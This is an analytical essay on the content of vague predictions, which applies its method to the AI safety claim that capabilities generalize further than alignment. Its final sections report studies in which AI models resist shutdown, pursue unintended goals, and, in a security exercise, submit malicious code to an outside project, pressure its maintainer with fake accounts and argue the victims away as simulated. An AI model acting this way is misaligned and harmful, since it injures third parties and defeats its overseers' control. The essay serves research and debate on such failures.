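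In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper complained that soothsayers, astrologers among them, "predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail". He thought that some early Marxist predictions had been testable and had failed. Marx's later followers, in his view, then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which left their claims vague too. His remedy in both cases was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He doubted that psychoanalysts could do this, because concepts such as ambivalence would make it hard for them to agree on what would count as a refutation.

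Popper said both that vague predictions can hardly fail and that they are irrefutable. These are different faults, since a prediction that can hardly fail still has a few potential falsifiers. To tell them apart, we need a way to describe the content of a claim that has no single exact meaning.

### Guaranteed and possible content

In supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it exact, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. We propose adapting this idea to empirical content, though the adaptation is not an established theory.

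Call each admissible way of making a claim exact a *sharpening*. Write F(x, s) for the class of potential falsifiers that claim x has on sharpening s. Then:

- The *guaranteed content* of x is everything that belongs to F(x, s) for every s, so it is what x forbids on all its sharpenings.
- The *possible content* of x is everything that belongs to F(x, s) for at least one s.
- x *outranks* y if, on every sharpening, F(x, s) contains everything in F(y, s) and something else as well.

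Suppose a laboratory will give a new AI system seven orders to shut down and count how many it disobeys. There are eight possible outcomes, from 0 to 7. Three forecasters make these claims:

- *u*: The system will rarely disobey.
- *v*: The system will rarely disobey, but it will do so at least once.
- *w*: The system will disobey at most twice.

Suppose everyone accepts that "rarely" could mean at most one, at most two or at most three times in seven. The table lists the outcomes that each claim rules out.

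| | "Rarely" = at most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | Guaranteed content | Possible content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 2–7 | 3–7 | 4–7 | 4–7 | 2–7 |
| *v* | 0, 2–7 | 0, 3–7 | 0, 4–7 | 0, 4–7 | 0, 2–7 |
| *w* | 3–7 | 3–7 | 3–7 | 3–7 | 3–7 |

*v* outranks *u* because, on every sharpening, it forbids everything *u* forbids and also the outcome 0. So we can sometimes rank two vague claims without settling what the vague word means. But we can't rank *u* and *w* this way, because *u* forbids more than *w* if "rarely" means at most once, and less if it means at most three times.

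Ranking *v* above *u* requires sharpening "rarely" the same way in both claims. If the first forecaster means at most once and the second means at most three times, *u* forbids 2 to 7 and *v* forbids 0 and 4 to 7, so neither set of forbidden counts includes the other. Using one sharpening for both claims is reasonable when one person revises a claim or when two people have agreed on their terms. Rival camps may use the same word differently, and then many rankings disappear.

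If the system disobeys two or three orders, it's unclear whether *u* was right, because these outcomes belong to its possible content but not to its guaranteed content. A forecaster who never has to choose a sharpening can exploit this gap by sounding, before the test, as if the claim forbids any count from 2 to 7, and then admitting error only if the count is 4 or more. Popper's soothsayer does the same thing on a larger scale. A prediction can hardly fail if its guaranteed content is small, and it is irrefutable if that content is empty. The claim about "enough" training is irrefutable as long as every amount of training is an admissible sharpening.

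Ambiguity often does less harm. If one test defeats all five systems, then each system fails at least one test, so the first meaning of that sentence entails the second. The sentence's guaranteed content is therefore that of the second, weaker meaning, and readers can hold its author to that much whichever meaning the author intended.

### The list of sharpenings is vague too

One objection is that "rarely" has no exact list of sharpenings. Some people would accept four times in seven as rare, or at least not be sure that this is wrong. By listing three cut-offs, we have replaced a vague word with an exact but arbitrary list. Supervaluationists face the same objection, which philosophers call the problem of higher-order vagueness.

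The objection is correct, but some results don't depend on where the list ends. A longer list can only shrink a claim's guaranteed content, enlarge its possible content and remove rankings, so we can start with a generous list and see which rankings remain. *v* outranks *u* for every cut-off from one to seven, so we can rank them without deciding which cut-offs are admissible. When a ranking does depend on the list, as with *u* and *w*, people who disagree about it at least learn which cut-off they disagree about.

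However, if we read "rarely" so generously that it can mean as many as seven times in seven, *u* has no guaranteed content. We have to set a limit, but we can't derive it from logic. The best guide is probably evidence of how people use the word.

### Counts that change with the vocabulary

Even exact claims can be hard to compare by counting what they forbid, because the count can depend on which terms we treat as basic. David Miller found this problem in the 1970s while criticizing attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth, such as by counting its mistakes.

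Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy weather, making one mistake. Another predicted cold, dry and calm weather, making three. Miller introduced two new words. Weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is hot and windy or cold and calm. In this vocabulary, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", which has three mistakes. The second becomes "cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan", which has one. Both vocabularies can describe all the same weather equally fully, but the choice between them changes which forecast counts as closer to the truth.

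The same trick works on content if we count how many reports about a single feature a claim contradicts. Compare two claims:

- "It will be rainy and windy."
- "It will be hot, rainy and windy, or else cold, dry and calm."

Changing the vocabulary reverses which claim contradicts more single-feature reports. In the ordinary vocabulary, the first claim contradicts two, "It is dry" and "It is calm". The second contradicts none, because it allows either value of each feature. In Miller's vocabulary, the second claim becomes "It will be Minnesotan and Arizonan", which contradicts two single-feature reports. The first now contradicts none, because rainy and windy weather is both Minnesotan and Arizonan if hot, and neither if cold.

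Counting complete weather reports avoids this reversal, because each claim forbids six of the eight possible combinations in either vocabulary. But the list of complete reports also depends on what the vocabulary distinguishes. In the shutdown test, *w* forbids five of the eight possible totals, while "The system will disobey three or four times" forbids six. If the laboratory instead records which of the seven orders the system disobeyed, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible records. *w* forbids 99 of them and the other claim forbids 58, because totals of three and four can each occur in more ways than any other total. Neither list is wrong, but they put the claims in opposite orders when all the possibilities on each list have equal weight.

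The ranking of *v* above *u* uses only the subclass relation on each sharpening, with no counting. Renaming or subdividing the outcomes cannot reverse that relation, so the ranking is safe from such changes.

The usual reply to Miller is that some predicates are privileged, since heat, rain and wind are real features of the weather and "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound of two of them. Miller answered that the definitions work in both directions. Someone who grew up with the other vocabulary would define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan", and would find our word just as artificial. Logic alone gives no reason to choose one vocabulary over the other, but the instruments and laws of meteorology concern temperature and rainfall, so anyone who wants to predict the weather has good reason to prefer the ordinary terms.

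Privileged predicates are harder to identify in claims about AI. On a simple definition, a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question honestly if it believes "yes" and says "yes", or believes "no" and says "no". This has the same form as "Minnesotan", but honesty may well be the more useful term for predicting what a chatbot will do next. Until researchers know which terms predict best, a count of what two claims forbid may partly reflect the choice of terms.

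### How differently people read the same words

Researchers have measured how people translate words of probability into numbers. Sherman Kent, who worked on US intelligence estimates in the early Cold War, discovered by accident how much these translations varied. In March 1951 an official estimate concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

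Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed on the sentence, but their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance. He then drew up a chart in which, for example, "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could give no odds, and never to strengthen it with an adjective. Some colleagues objected that the chart gave language a false precision. Kent called them the "poets" and eventually stopped trying to get the chart into every estimate.

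To check how widespread the disagreement was, Kent's contemporary Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about 41 expressions in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of respondents chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20 percent said no figure applied. Only 16 expressions met this standard. "Probably" passed easily, with 90 percent of analysts within 10 points of 75 percent. "Serious possibility" failed, because only 49 percent of analysts were near the most common answer and significant numbers gave answers anywhere from 25 to 95 percent.

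Wark also asked about time, a frequent source of trouble in forecasts about AI. Hardly anyone objected to giving figures for the "next few years", but 19 percent took it to mean two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five. If a forecaster predicts something in the next few years and it happens in the fifth year, readers will disagree about whether the forecast was right.

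Official definitions of phrases such as "very unlikely" only partly align how people read them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the writer meant. They compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53 percent. The average was 32 percent when people saw only the words and 66 percent when the official range appeared in brackets beside them. A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up note made little difference. In an earlier study of climate reports that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants clicked on such a link only one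 time in eight.

The largest open data set comes from an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, which the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran and described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Each participant gave a percentage for 19 phrases, which appeared in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the answers, including the range that remains after setting aside the highest and lowest tenths:

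| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80 percent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90–99 |
| Likely | 75 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 25–80 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 |
| Might happen | 40 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 5–30 |

If we treat each participant's reading as one sharpening of the phrases, some comparisons are robust. Almost everybody gave "almost certain" a higher probability than most people gave "likely". But some readers take "realistic possibility" to mean more likely than not and others take it to mean quite unlikely, while British officials use it for a chance of 40 to 50 percent. Kucharski also asked participants whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, and they split almost evenly. The participants were mostly well-educated native English speakers, so other groups may read these words differently.

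Context also changes what probability people take a phrase to mean. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Among equally common events, they read it as higher when the consequences are more severe. An AI catastrophe would be both unprecedented and severe, so when a warning calls one "possible", the first effect lowers the probability readers infer and the second raises it.

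Language models have learned much of this pattern. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, ten times each, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do. The largest disagreement was over "possible", which the models placed at about 51 percent on average, compared with about 37 percent in a summary of 20 older studies of people. Petridis and colleagues point out that human usage may have changed since those studies.

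Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number and asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, was off by 4.5 points on average. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

In a second study, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's hedges indicate whether its answers are right. They collected the numbers people attach to 115 hedging phrases and used them to score the hedges in models' answers to test questions. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then derived separate numbers for each model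 from how often it was right when it used each phrase. A reader who applies the human meaning of "likely" to a language model's forecast may therefore be using the wrong sharpening.

Directional claims are also vague, because they give the direction of a change but not its size. Petridis and colleagues note that "more likely" could describe a rise from 10 to 15 percent or from 40 to 90 percent. A reader who takes "AI accidents are becoming more likely" as a reason for urgent action has probably assumed something about the size of the rise.

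Replacing a vague word with a number doesn't make a forecast of a single event refutable, because a 70 percent chance of rain allows for a dry day. According to SuperSummary, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in their book *Superforecasting*, call treating such a forecast as mistaken merely because the day was dry the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". Observers can test the number over many 70 percent forecasts by checking whether about 70 percent of the events happened.

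### Ballmer's iPhone forecast

Tetlock and Gardner also discuss a forecast that often appears on lists of the worst technology predictions. In April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, told *USA Today*, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share" (Lieberman, 2007).

Whether Ballmer's prediction about the iPhone was right depends on what his words mean, according to Shortform's summary *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*. He didn't specify in his prediction whether he was talking about the United States or the world, about smartphones or all mobile phones, or how large a market share would be significant. The iPhone had 42 percent of the US smartphone market but only 6 percent of the global market for all mobile phones. TahawulTech's review of predictions for 2013 put Apple's share of the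 smartphone operating system market at 14.9 percent.

We can combine these three markets with three possible cut-offs for "significant", chosen here for illustration:

| A significant share is at least | All phones worldwide (6%) | Smartphones worldwide (14.9%) | US smartphones (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 percent | right | wrong | wrong |
| 20 percent | right | right | wrong |

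Ballmer was wrong on six of the nine sharpenings and right on three. The figures therefore fall within his forecast's possible content but not its guaranteed content. His wording alone doesn't justify ridiculing or defending him.

Later in the interview, Ballmer said that of "the 1.3 billion phones that get sold", he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60, 70 or 80 percent than in the 2 or 3 percent that Apple might get. Only worldwide sales of all mobile phones were that high, so we can drop the last two columns. MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) printed these sentences the next day. Fortune (2017) left them out of its collection of quotations for the iPhone's tenth anniversary, so its readers could easily have judged him by the wrong market.

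"Significant" still has no agreed cut-off. Among Wark's respondents, 34 percent refused to give a range for a "significant" portion, and the most common answer from the rest was 20 to 50 percent. By that range, 6 percent was not significant and Ballmer's verbal forecast was right. His rough number was too low, since 6 percent is at least twice the 2 or 3 percent he mentioned, but he hedged it with "might", which makes it hard to hold him to it.

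Ballmer didn't give a date either, which makes the forecast bolder unless he meant only the next few years. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) criticized the forecast for its boldness, using it as an example of poor judgment. They argued that it left Microsoft no room to consider other scenarios. Their criticism is reasonable whatever "significant" means, because it concerns Ballmer's certainty rather than the iPhone's eventual share.

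Suppose a rival forecaster had said in 2007 that Apple would never sell as many as 4 percent of the world's phones in any year. Without the rest of Ballmer's interview, we can't rank the two forecasts overall, because his could be about US smartphones, and a claim about US smartphones can't be compared with one about all phones worldwide. Once the context fixes the market, the rival's forecast outranks Ballmer's on all three cut-offs, if both cover the same years. "Significant" is still vague, but this comparison only requires agreeing that a significant share is more than 4 percent.

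## What does "capabilities generalize further than alignment" rule out?

Ballmer's critics could look up the sales figures once they had settled which market he meant and what share was significant. To check whether "capabilities generalize further than alignment", we have to settle which AI systems the claim covers, what counts as alignment, and how to measure "further". The original wording partly specifies which systems it covers, but the familiar short form leaves that out.

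### Where the claim comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The full sentence is "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." The next item on the list repeats the claim with a weaker condition, "once they start to generalize at all".

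The same year, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares wrote about a "sharp left turn", the point at which a system starts to work very well far outside its training while its alignment fails to keep up. He first stated the idea in the short form, then restated it at the end with the condition "once capabilities start to generalize real well". He also predicted that this would happen.

The short form is stronger than either original because it also covers systems whose skills hardly extend beyond their training. Suppose somebody produces a well-behaved system as a counterexample, and a defender replies that its capabilities don't generalize far enough yet. This reply resembles that of the chatbot critic, who narrowed a claim to US companies after a French chatbot had refuted it. But Yudkowsky and Soares already included their restriction in 2022, so the reply would be a retreat only for someone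 who had defended the short form or the version with "at all".

### Why its defenders expect a gap

Yudkowsky's main argument is that the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training then corrects, but a system with an unwanted goal may do exactly what its developers want in every training case and something else later. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training slide into. In his account, the goal of that reasoning can vary freely, and no similar well pulls it toward what the developers want.

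Yudkowsky also argues that a few general principles of reasoning work in physics, engineering and business alike, while alignment has no comparably simple core for training to find. He and Soares think that skill and obedience conflict, because a good planner anticipates obstacles and being shut down is an obstacle to almost any plan. Their favorite precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection favored people who left more descendants but produced brains that could both reach the Moon and invent contraception.

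*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the AI company Goodfire, develops the argument about correction without a threshold. Suppose training leaves a system with a habit of starting the answer to every logarithm problem with the digit 2. If the system then designs a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and it can trace the error and drop the habit. Suppose training has also left it with a desire to make people depend on it. That desire causes no errors in its calculations, so the system will remove it only if its other desires favor doing so.

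There are good objections to this argument. Developers also train systems on human preferences, which corrects bad conduct too, at least when people notice it. Yudkowsky replies that human raters make systematic errors, which a system trained on their ratings also learns. Alignment may also be cheap, because a system that already understands what people want only needs to be trained to pursue it. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to write summaries cost thousands. The human precedent is also disputed, since people still eat, seek status and raise children, and it's unclear whether evolution "aimed" at anything more specific.

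These arguments don't all support the same claim. If contact with reality corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals, we should expect some gap between how far capabilities and alignment generalize in today's systems. The conflict between planning and obedience should appear only in systems that plan well enough to anticipate being shut down.

### Four exact readings

Suppose researchers agree on 100 environments unlike any in a system's training. In each one they set a pass mark for skill and another for conduct, meaning how often the system behaves as its developers intend. We can say that a system has *the gap* if it passes on skill in more of these environments than on conduct. At least four claims then go by the same name:

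- *Breadth*: Every AI system has the gap.
- *Default*: Every AI system has the gap if its developers used ordinary training methods and took no further step to make its values robust.
- *Threshold*: Every AI system above a stated level of capability has the gap.
- *Wrong goal*: Whenever an AI system fails on conduct in some of the environments, in most of those it keeps its skill and uses it to pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend.

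| Reading | A report that would contradict it | Could we observe it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Some system passes on conduct in at least as many environments as on skill | Yes |
| Default | A system with only ordinary training does so | Yes, if its developers disclose the training |
| Threshold | A system above the stated level does so | Only if such a system exists |
| Wrong goal | A system loses its skill in at least half of the environments where its conduct fails | Yes |

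Breadth is almost certainly false. An old chatbot that gives polite, harmless and wrong answers to hard mathematics problems behaves well in many environments where it lacks the skill to succeed. The short form is therefore easy to refute as a claim about all systems, and refuting it should not count against Yudkowsky or Soares.

Default leaves out part of what people mean by the claim. Defenders of the claim often say that ordinary training never instills the intended values, so there is nothing to generalize. The Goodfire essay argues that trainers may reward the wrong behavior even within the training environment, because they don't recognize what an aligned system would do there. Testing behavior in new environments can't distinguish a system that never had the right values from one that had them and lost them. It also can't establish that a system's values are robust, since a defender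 can always say that those values would have failed in the 101st environment. The wording above avoids this reply by limiting the claim to the agreed list.

Threshold also has a stronger version, in which the gap appears *only* above the stated level. Any existing system below that level would contradict this version if it had the gap. Neither Yudkowsky's sentence nor Soares's includes the "only", but Soares expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He imagines a company whose AI answers moral questions well and lets its operators remove it from video games. The company concludes that alignment was easy, and then the system crosses the threshold and starts resisting shutdown.

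For Wrong goal, researchers need a way to recognize a system's goal from outside. They could require that the system reach the same unintended outcome from several starting points. Small demonstrations of this already exist. In one, an AI that had learned to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin elsewhere. This shows that a system can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that most failures of conduct are like this.

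### How the readings rank

Breadth entails both Default and Threshold, because each covers only some of the systems that Breadth covers. Breadth therefore has more content than either by Popper's subclass relation. Default and Threshold can't be ranked against each other this way, because a weak system with ordinary training and no gap would refute Default but not Threshold, and a highly capable system with special training and no gap would refute Threshold but not Default.

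Soares's claim seems to include both restrictions. He expects alignment to fail "by default", and he calls for technical work to keep a system aligned through the left turn or to realign it afterwards. On this reading, he claims that every system above the threshold that had only ordinary training has the gap. Default and Threshold each entail this, so it has less content than either and much less than the short form.

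Wrong goal is non-comparable with Breadth, as two invented systems show:

| Number of environments | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on skill and conduct | 60 | 60 |
| Passes on skill only | 15 | 10 |
| Passes on conduct only | 5 | 25 |
| Fails on both | 20 | 5 |

System 1 passes on skill in 75 environments and on conduct in 65, so it has the gap that Breadth requires. But it keeps its skill in only 15 of the 35 environments where its conduct fails, which refutes Wrong goal. System 2 refutes Breadth, because it passes on conduct in 85 environments and on skill in only 70. It keeps its skill in 10 of the 15 environments where its conduct fails, and if it pursues an unintended goal in those 10, it fits Wrong goal. System 2 misbehaves less often than System 1, but a larger share of its misbehavior is competent, and people who make the claim worry about competent misbehavior.

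### What the condition removes

Threshold makes no claim about systems below the stated level, so results from those systems can't falsify it. Suppose researchers test eight systems, each with an independent prior probability of 50% of having the gap. Breadth then has eight bits of content for this test. If only two of the systems are above the stated level, Threshold has two bits. If none are, it has zero bits, and the results can't count for or against it.

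The claim's guaranteed content is even smaller when nobody states the level, because readers can make "far" precise in many ways. The guaranteed content then includes only reports about systems that are above the threshold on every reading. If "far" means "at all", today's chatbots plausibly qualify, since they solve many problems that were not in their training data. Soares has a much higher level in mind. He describes a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly.

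Soares said what would change his mind. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, though he noted that this would come too late to be useful. A better technical understanding of intelligence might also convince him, as might systems that pass some earlier capability threshold without a left turn. He couldn't specify that threshold and hoped to know it when he saw it, so it doesn't help other people test the claim. He also said in advance that language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions would not count against his view. This is good practice, because nobody can accuse him of inventing the exemption later.

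His further prediction that some system will cross the threshold has no date, so by itself it has no empirical content.

### "Further" has no unit

The definition of the gap relies on pass marks, so the result can depend on where they are set. Suppose a system succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks in familiar settings and 60 percent in a new one, while its rate of good conduct falls from 99 to 90 percent. In the new setting, it passes only on skill if the pass marks are 50 percent for skill and 95 percent for conduct, but only on conduct if they are 70 and 85 percent.

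Comparing the two declines directly doesn't settle the matter either:

| Measure | Skill (80 to 60) | Conduct (99 to 90) | Which generalized further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 20 | 9 | Alignment |
| Share of the old rate retained | 75% | 91% | Alignment |
| Growth in failures | 2-fold | 10-fold | Capabilities |
| Fall in the odds of success | 2.7-fold | 11-fold | Capabilities |

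The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so the odds for skill fall from 4:1 to 1.5:1, and the odds for conduct fall from 99:1 to 9:1.

All four measures are reasonable for some purpose. A company that wants a certain amount of finished work cares what share of its output it keeps. A safety team that prepared for one bad act in every hundred tasks, and now faces ten, cares about the growth in failures. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern rare, severe failures, so their defenders would probably choose a measure of growth in failures. They should state that choice, because measuring the share of output kept leads to the opposite conclusion from the same data.

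Suppose skill again falls from 80 to 60 percent, and conduct starts at 99 percent. If conduct ends at 98 percent or higher, capabilities haven't generalized further on any of the four measures. If it ends below about 74 percent, they have on all four. Between those values, the measures disagree. So unless someone specifies a measure, "capabilities generalized further" definitely rules out only final conduct of 98 percent or higher. Depending on the measure, it could rule out everything down to about 74 percent.

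The four measures agree in some cases. If skill and conduct start at the same rate, whichever ends lower has done worse on all four. Researchers could arrange this by making the conduct tests harder until the system passes only 80 percent of them in familiar settings, but the result may then depend on which hard tests they choose. The measures also agree if conduct starts above skill and ends below it. If conduct fell from 99 to 50 percent while skill still fell from 80 to 60, capabilities would have generalized further on every measure. Critics and defenders who can't agree on a unit could still agree to look for such crossings.

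### The claim that alignment generalizes further

Some researchers hold the opposite view. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a conjecture in a paper on training with human feedback. Such training often uses one model to write answers and another, the *reward model*, to score them. The conjecture is that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers.

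Millidge gives several reasons to expect this more generally. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and most people can tell whether an outcome would be good long before they can bring it about. Young children, for example, know what they want but are bad at getting it. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad, but it has no equally easy rule to follow when it's unsure how to act. Reward models also tend to be small additions to a large model and take little effort to train. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because the addition draws on everything the large model has already learned.

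Millidge mostly uses "alignment" to mean the ability to judge outcomes. He grants that it isn't fully clear how to instill values in a system that acts, and that a capable system may find and exploit the errors of a weaker reward model. So a system would contradict his claim if it could bring about outcomes in situations where it misjudges whether they are good, but not if it judged correctly and then did the wrong thing.

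Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a different claim about alignment *techniques*, which he expects to keep working when developers find better ways to build capable systems. He lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with any technique. For example, developers who can train one kind of model on human feedback should be able to train a new kind the same way after some ordinary engineering. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure. He proposes testing the claim by picking a technique and an advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. His two lists give 88 pairs, and a single pair in which the technique became useless would contradict him.

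Pope also disputes the precedent from evolution. By his estimate, a human brain makes more than a billion small learning updates in the time evolution takes to make one. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Once culture could pass on even one part in ten thousand of it, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than it had through evolution. On this account, our ancestors' abilities grew suddenly because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost. AI developers don't train millions of systems and delete what each has learned, so Pope sees no similar source of sudden gains. He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems do the research or gather their own training data, and he considers the latter riskier for alignment.

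### Do the two sides contradict each other?

Millidge and Soares may both be right. If a system correctly said that an act would harm people and then committed it with great skill, that would fit both Millidge's prediction that its judgment will generalize and Soares's prediction that its conduct won't. They disagree about whether good judgment will govern what a system does, not about the observation Millidge relies on most, since Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him.

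Pope and Soares contradict each other mainly about the future. Soares predicts that the techniques for keeping a system willing to shut down will "fall apart" when its capabilities leap ahead, while Pope predicts that techniques will mostly survive such leaps. A system that made a large leap and still accepted shutdown after the usual training would be evidence for Pope's prediction and against Soares's. Pope's eleven advances don't provide this evidence, because none of them took a system over the threshold Soares describes.

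Part of the remaining dispute may come from different assumptions about how autonomously an AI learns. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper can learn new mathematics by producing ideas, selecting the sound ones and building on them. If people take part in every step when an AI goes through this cycle, they can say what they want as each new possibility comes up. People often have preferences about things well beyond anyone's abilities. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a devastating virus can still be firmly against making one. It's therefore plausible that alignment generalizes further than capabilities when people are this involved.

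The arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares are strongest when an AI goes through the cycle alone for a long time and so changes its own options and concepts. Experiments and failed plans continue to correct its beliefs, but there may be nobody to correct how it extends its values to options its developers never considered.

This suggests two exact claims: closely supervised systems lack the gap, and systems that learn alone for long periods have it. The claims are compatible because they cover different systems, so no test of a single system could refute both. They may still support opposite forecasts if people disagree about which kind of system companies will build. An optimist would have to reject the second claim to conclude that autonomous systems will be safe.

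Even systems that don't accumulate lasting knowledge can now work alone for a long time. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes four incidents in which single copies of Anthropic's Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human checking each step, and reached real computer systems during security exercises. But the argument about autonomy requires systems that rebuild their own concepts over months, and these models did not do that.

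### Experiments on emergent misalignment and long tasks

Researchers have not directly tested Soares's version, since no system clearly meets his description of the threshold. Several experiments bear on the other readings.

In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a language model they had trained to write code with hidden security flaws began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The result shows that training on conduct in one narrow setting can have effects far outside it, which is evidence against the view that lessons about conduct stay local while skills spread. But the conduct that spread was bad, so the result doesn't show that good conduct spreads equally well. It also doesn't test Default, because ordinary developers don't deliberately train models to write insecure code.

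An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute is more relevant to the dispute between Millidge and Soares. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. It described the people it was attacking as simulated.

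Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the attack, when the model had a written summary of its work so far. They then added information to the summary, all of it suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In one set of runs the model continued its task, and in another the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They tested nine amounts of added information, from none to 16 pieces, with 25 continued runs of each.

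After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models showed a clear difference between what they said and what they did.

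This is good evidence that correct judgment doesn't guarantee good conduct, so results about judgment alone can't settle Breadth or Threshold. It also raises a problem for Millidge. With little added information, Mythos 5 often wrongly judged that the maintainer was simulated. One of its bad arguments was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored the conclusion that would let the model continue, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Its judgment seems to have become biased toward finishing the task while its skill at hacking remained. A defender of Millidge could fairly reply that this was a factual mistake, and that the model still knew that attacking a real person would be wrong.

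Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the new environment in this case was a familiar kind of work that lasted much longer. Without details of the training, they couldn't test this explanation, and we can't use the experiment to determine whether Default is true. The case does fit Wrong goal, since the model misbehaved while still able to plan and disguise an attack. But the researchers selected it because it had gone badly, so we can't infer from it whether most failures are of this kind.

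Their second experiment used 100 simulated security challenges. Each gave the model a permitted target and an account of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
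| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The rate for OpenAI's models rises from 0 to 7 to 32 percent as they become more capable, which fits Threshold but is hard to interpret. As the last column shows, GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no practical way to attack, so its rate of 0 may reflect a lack of skill. Measuring conduct by how often a system gets as far as a harmful act makes a weak system look better behaved than a strong one with the same inclinations, so part of any apparent gap would come from the measure itself. A fairer test would give every model an attack it could easily carry out.

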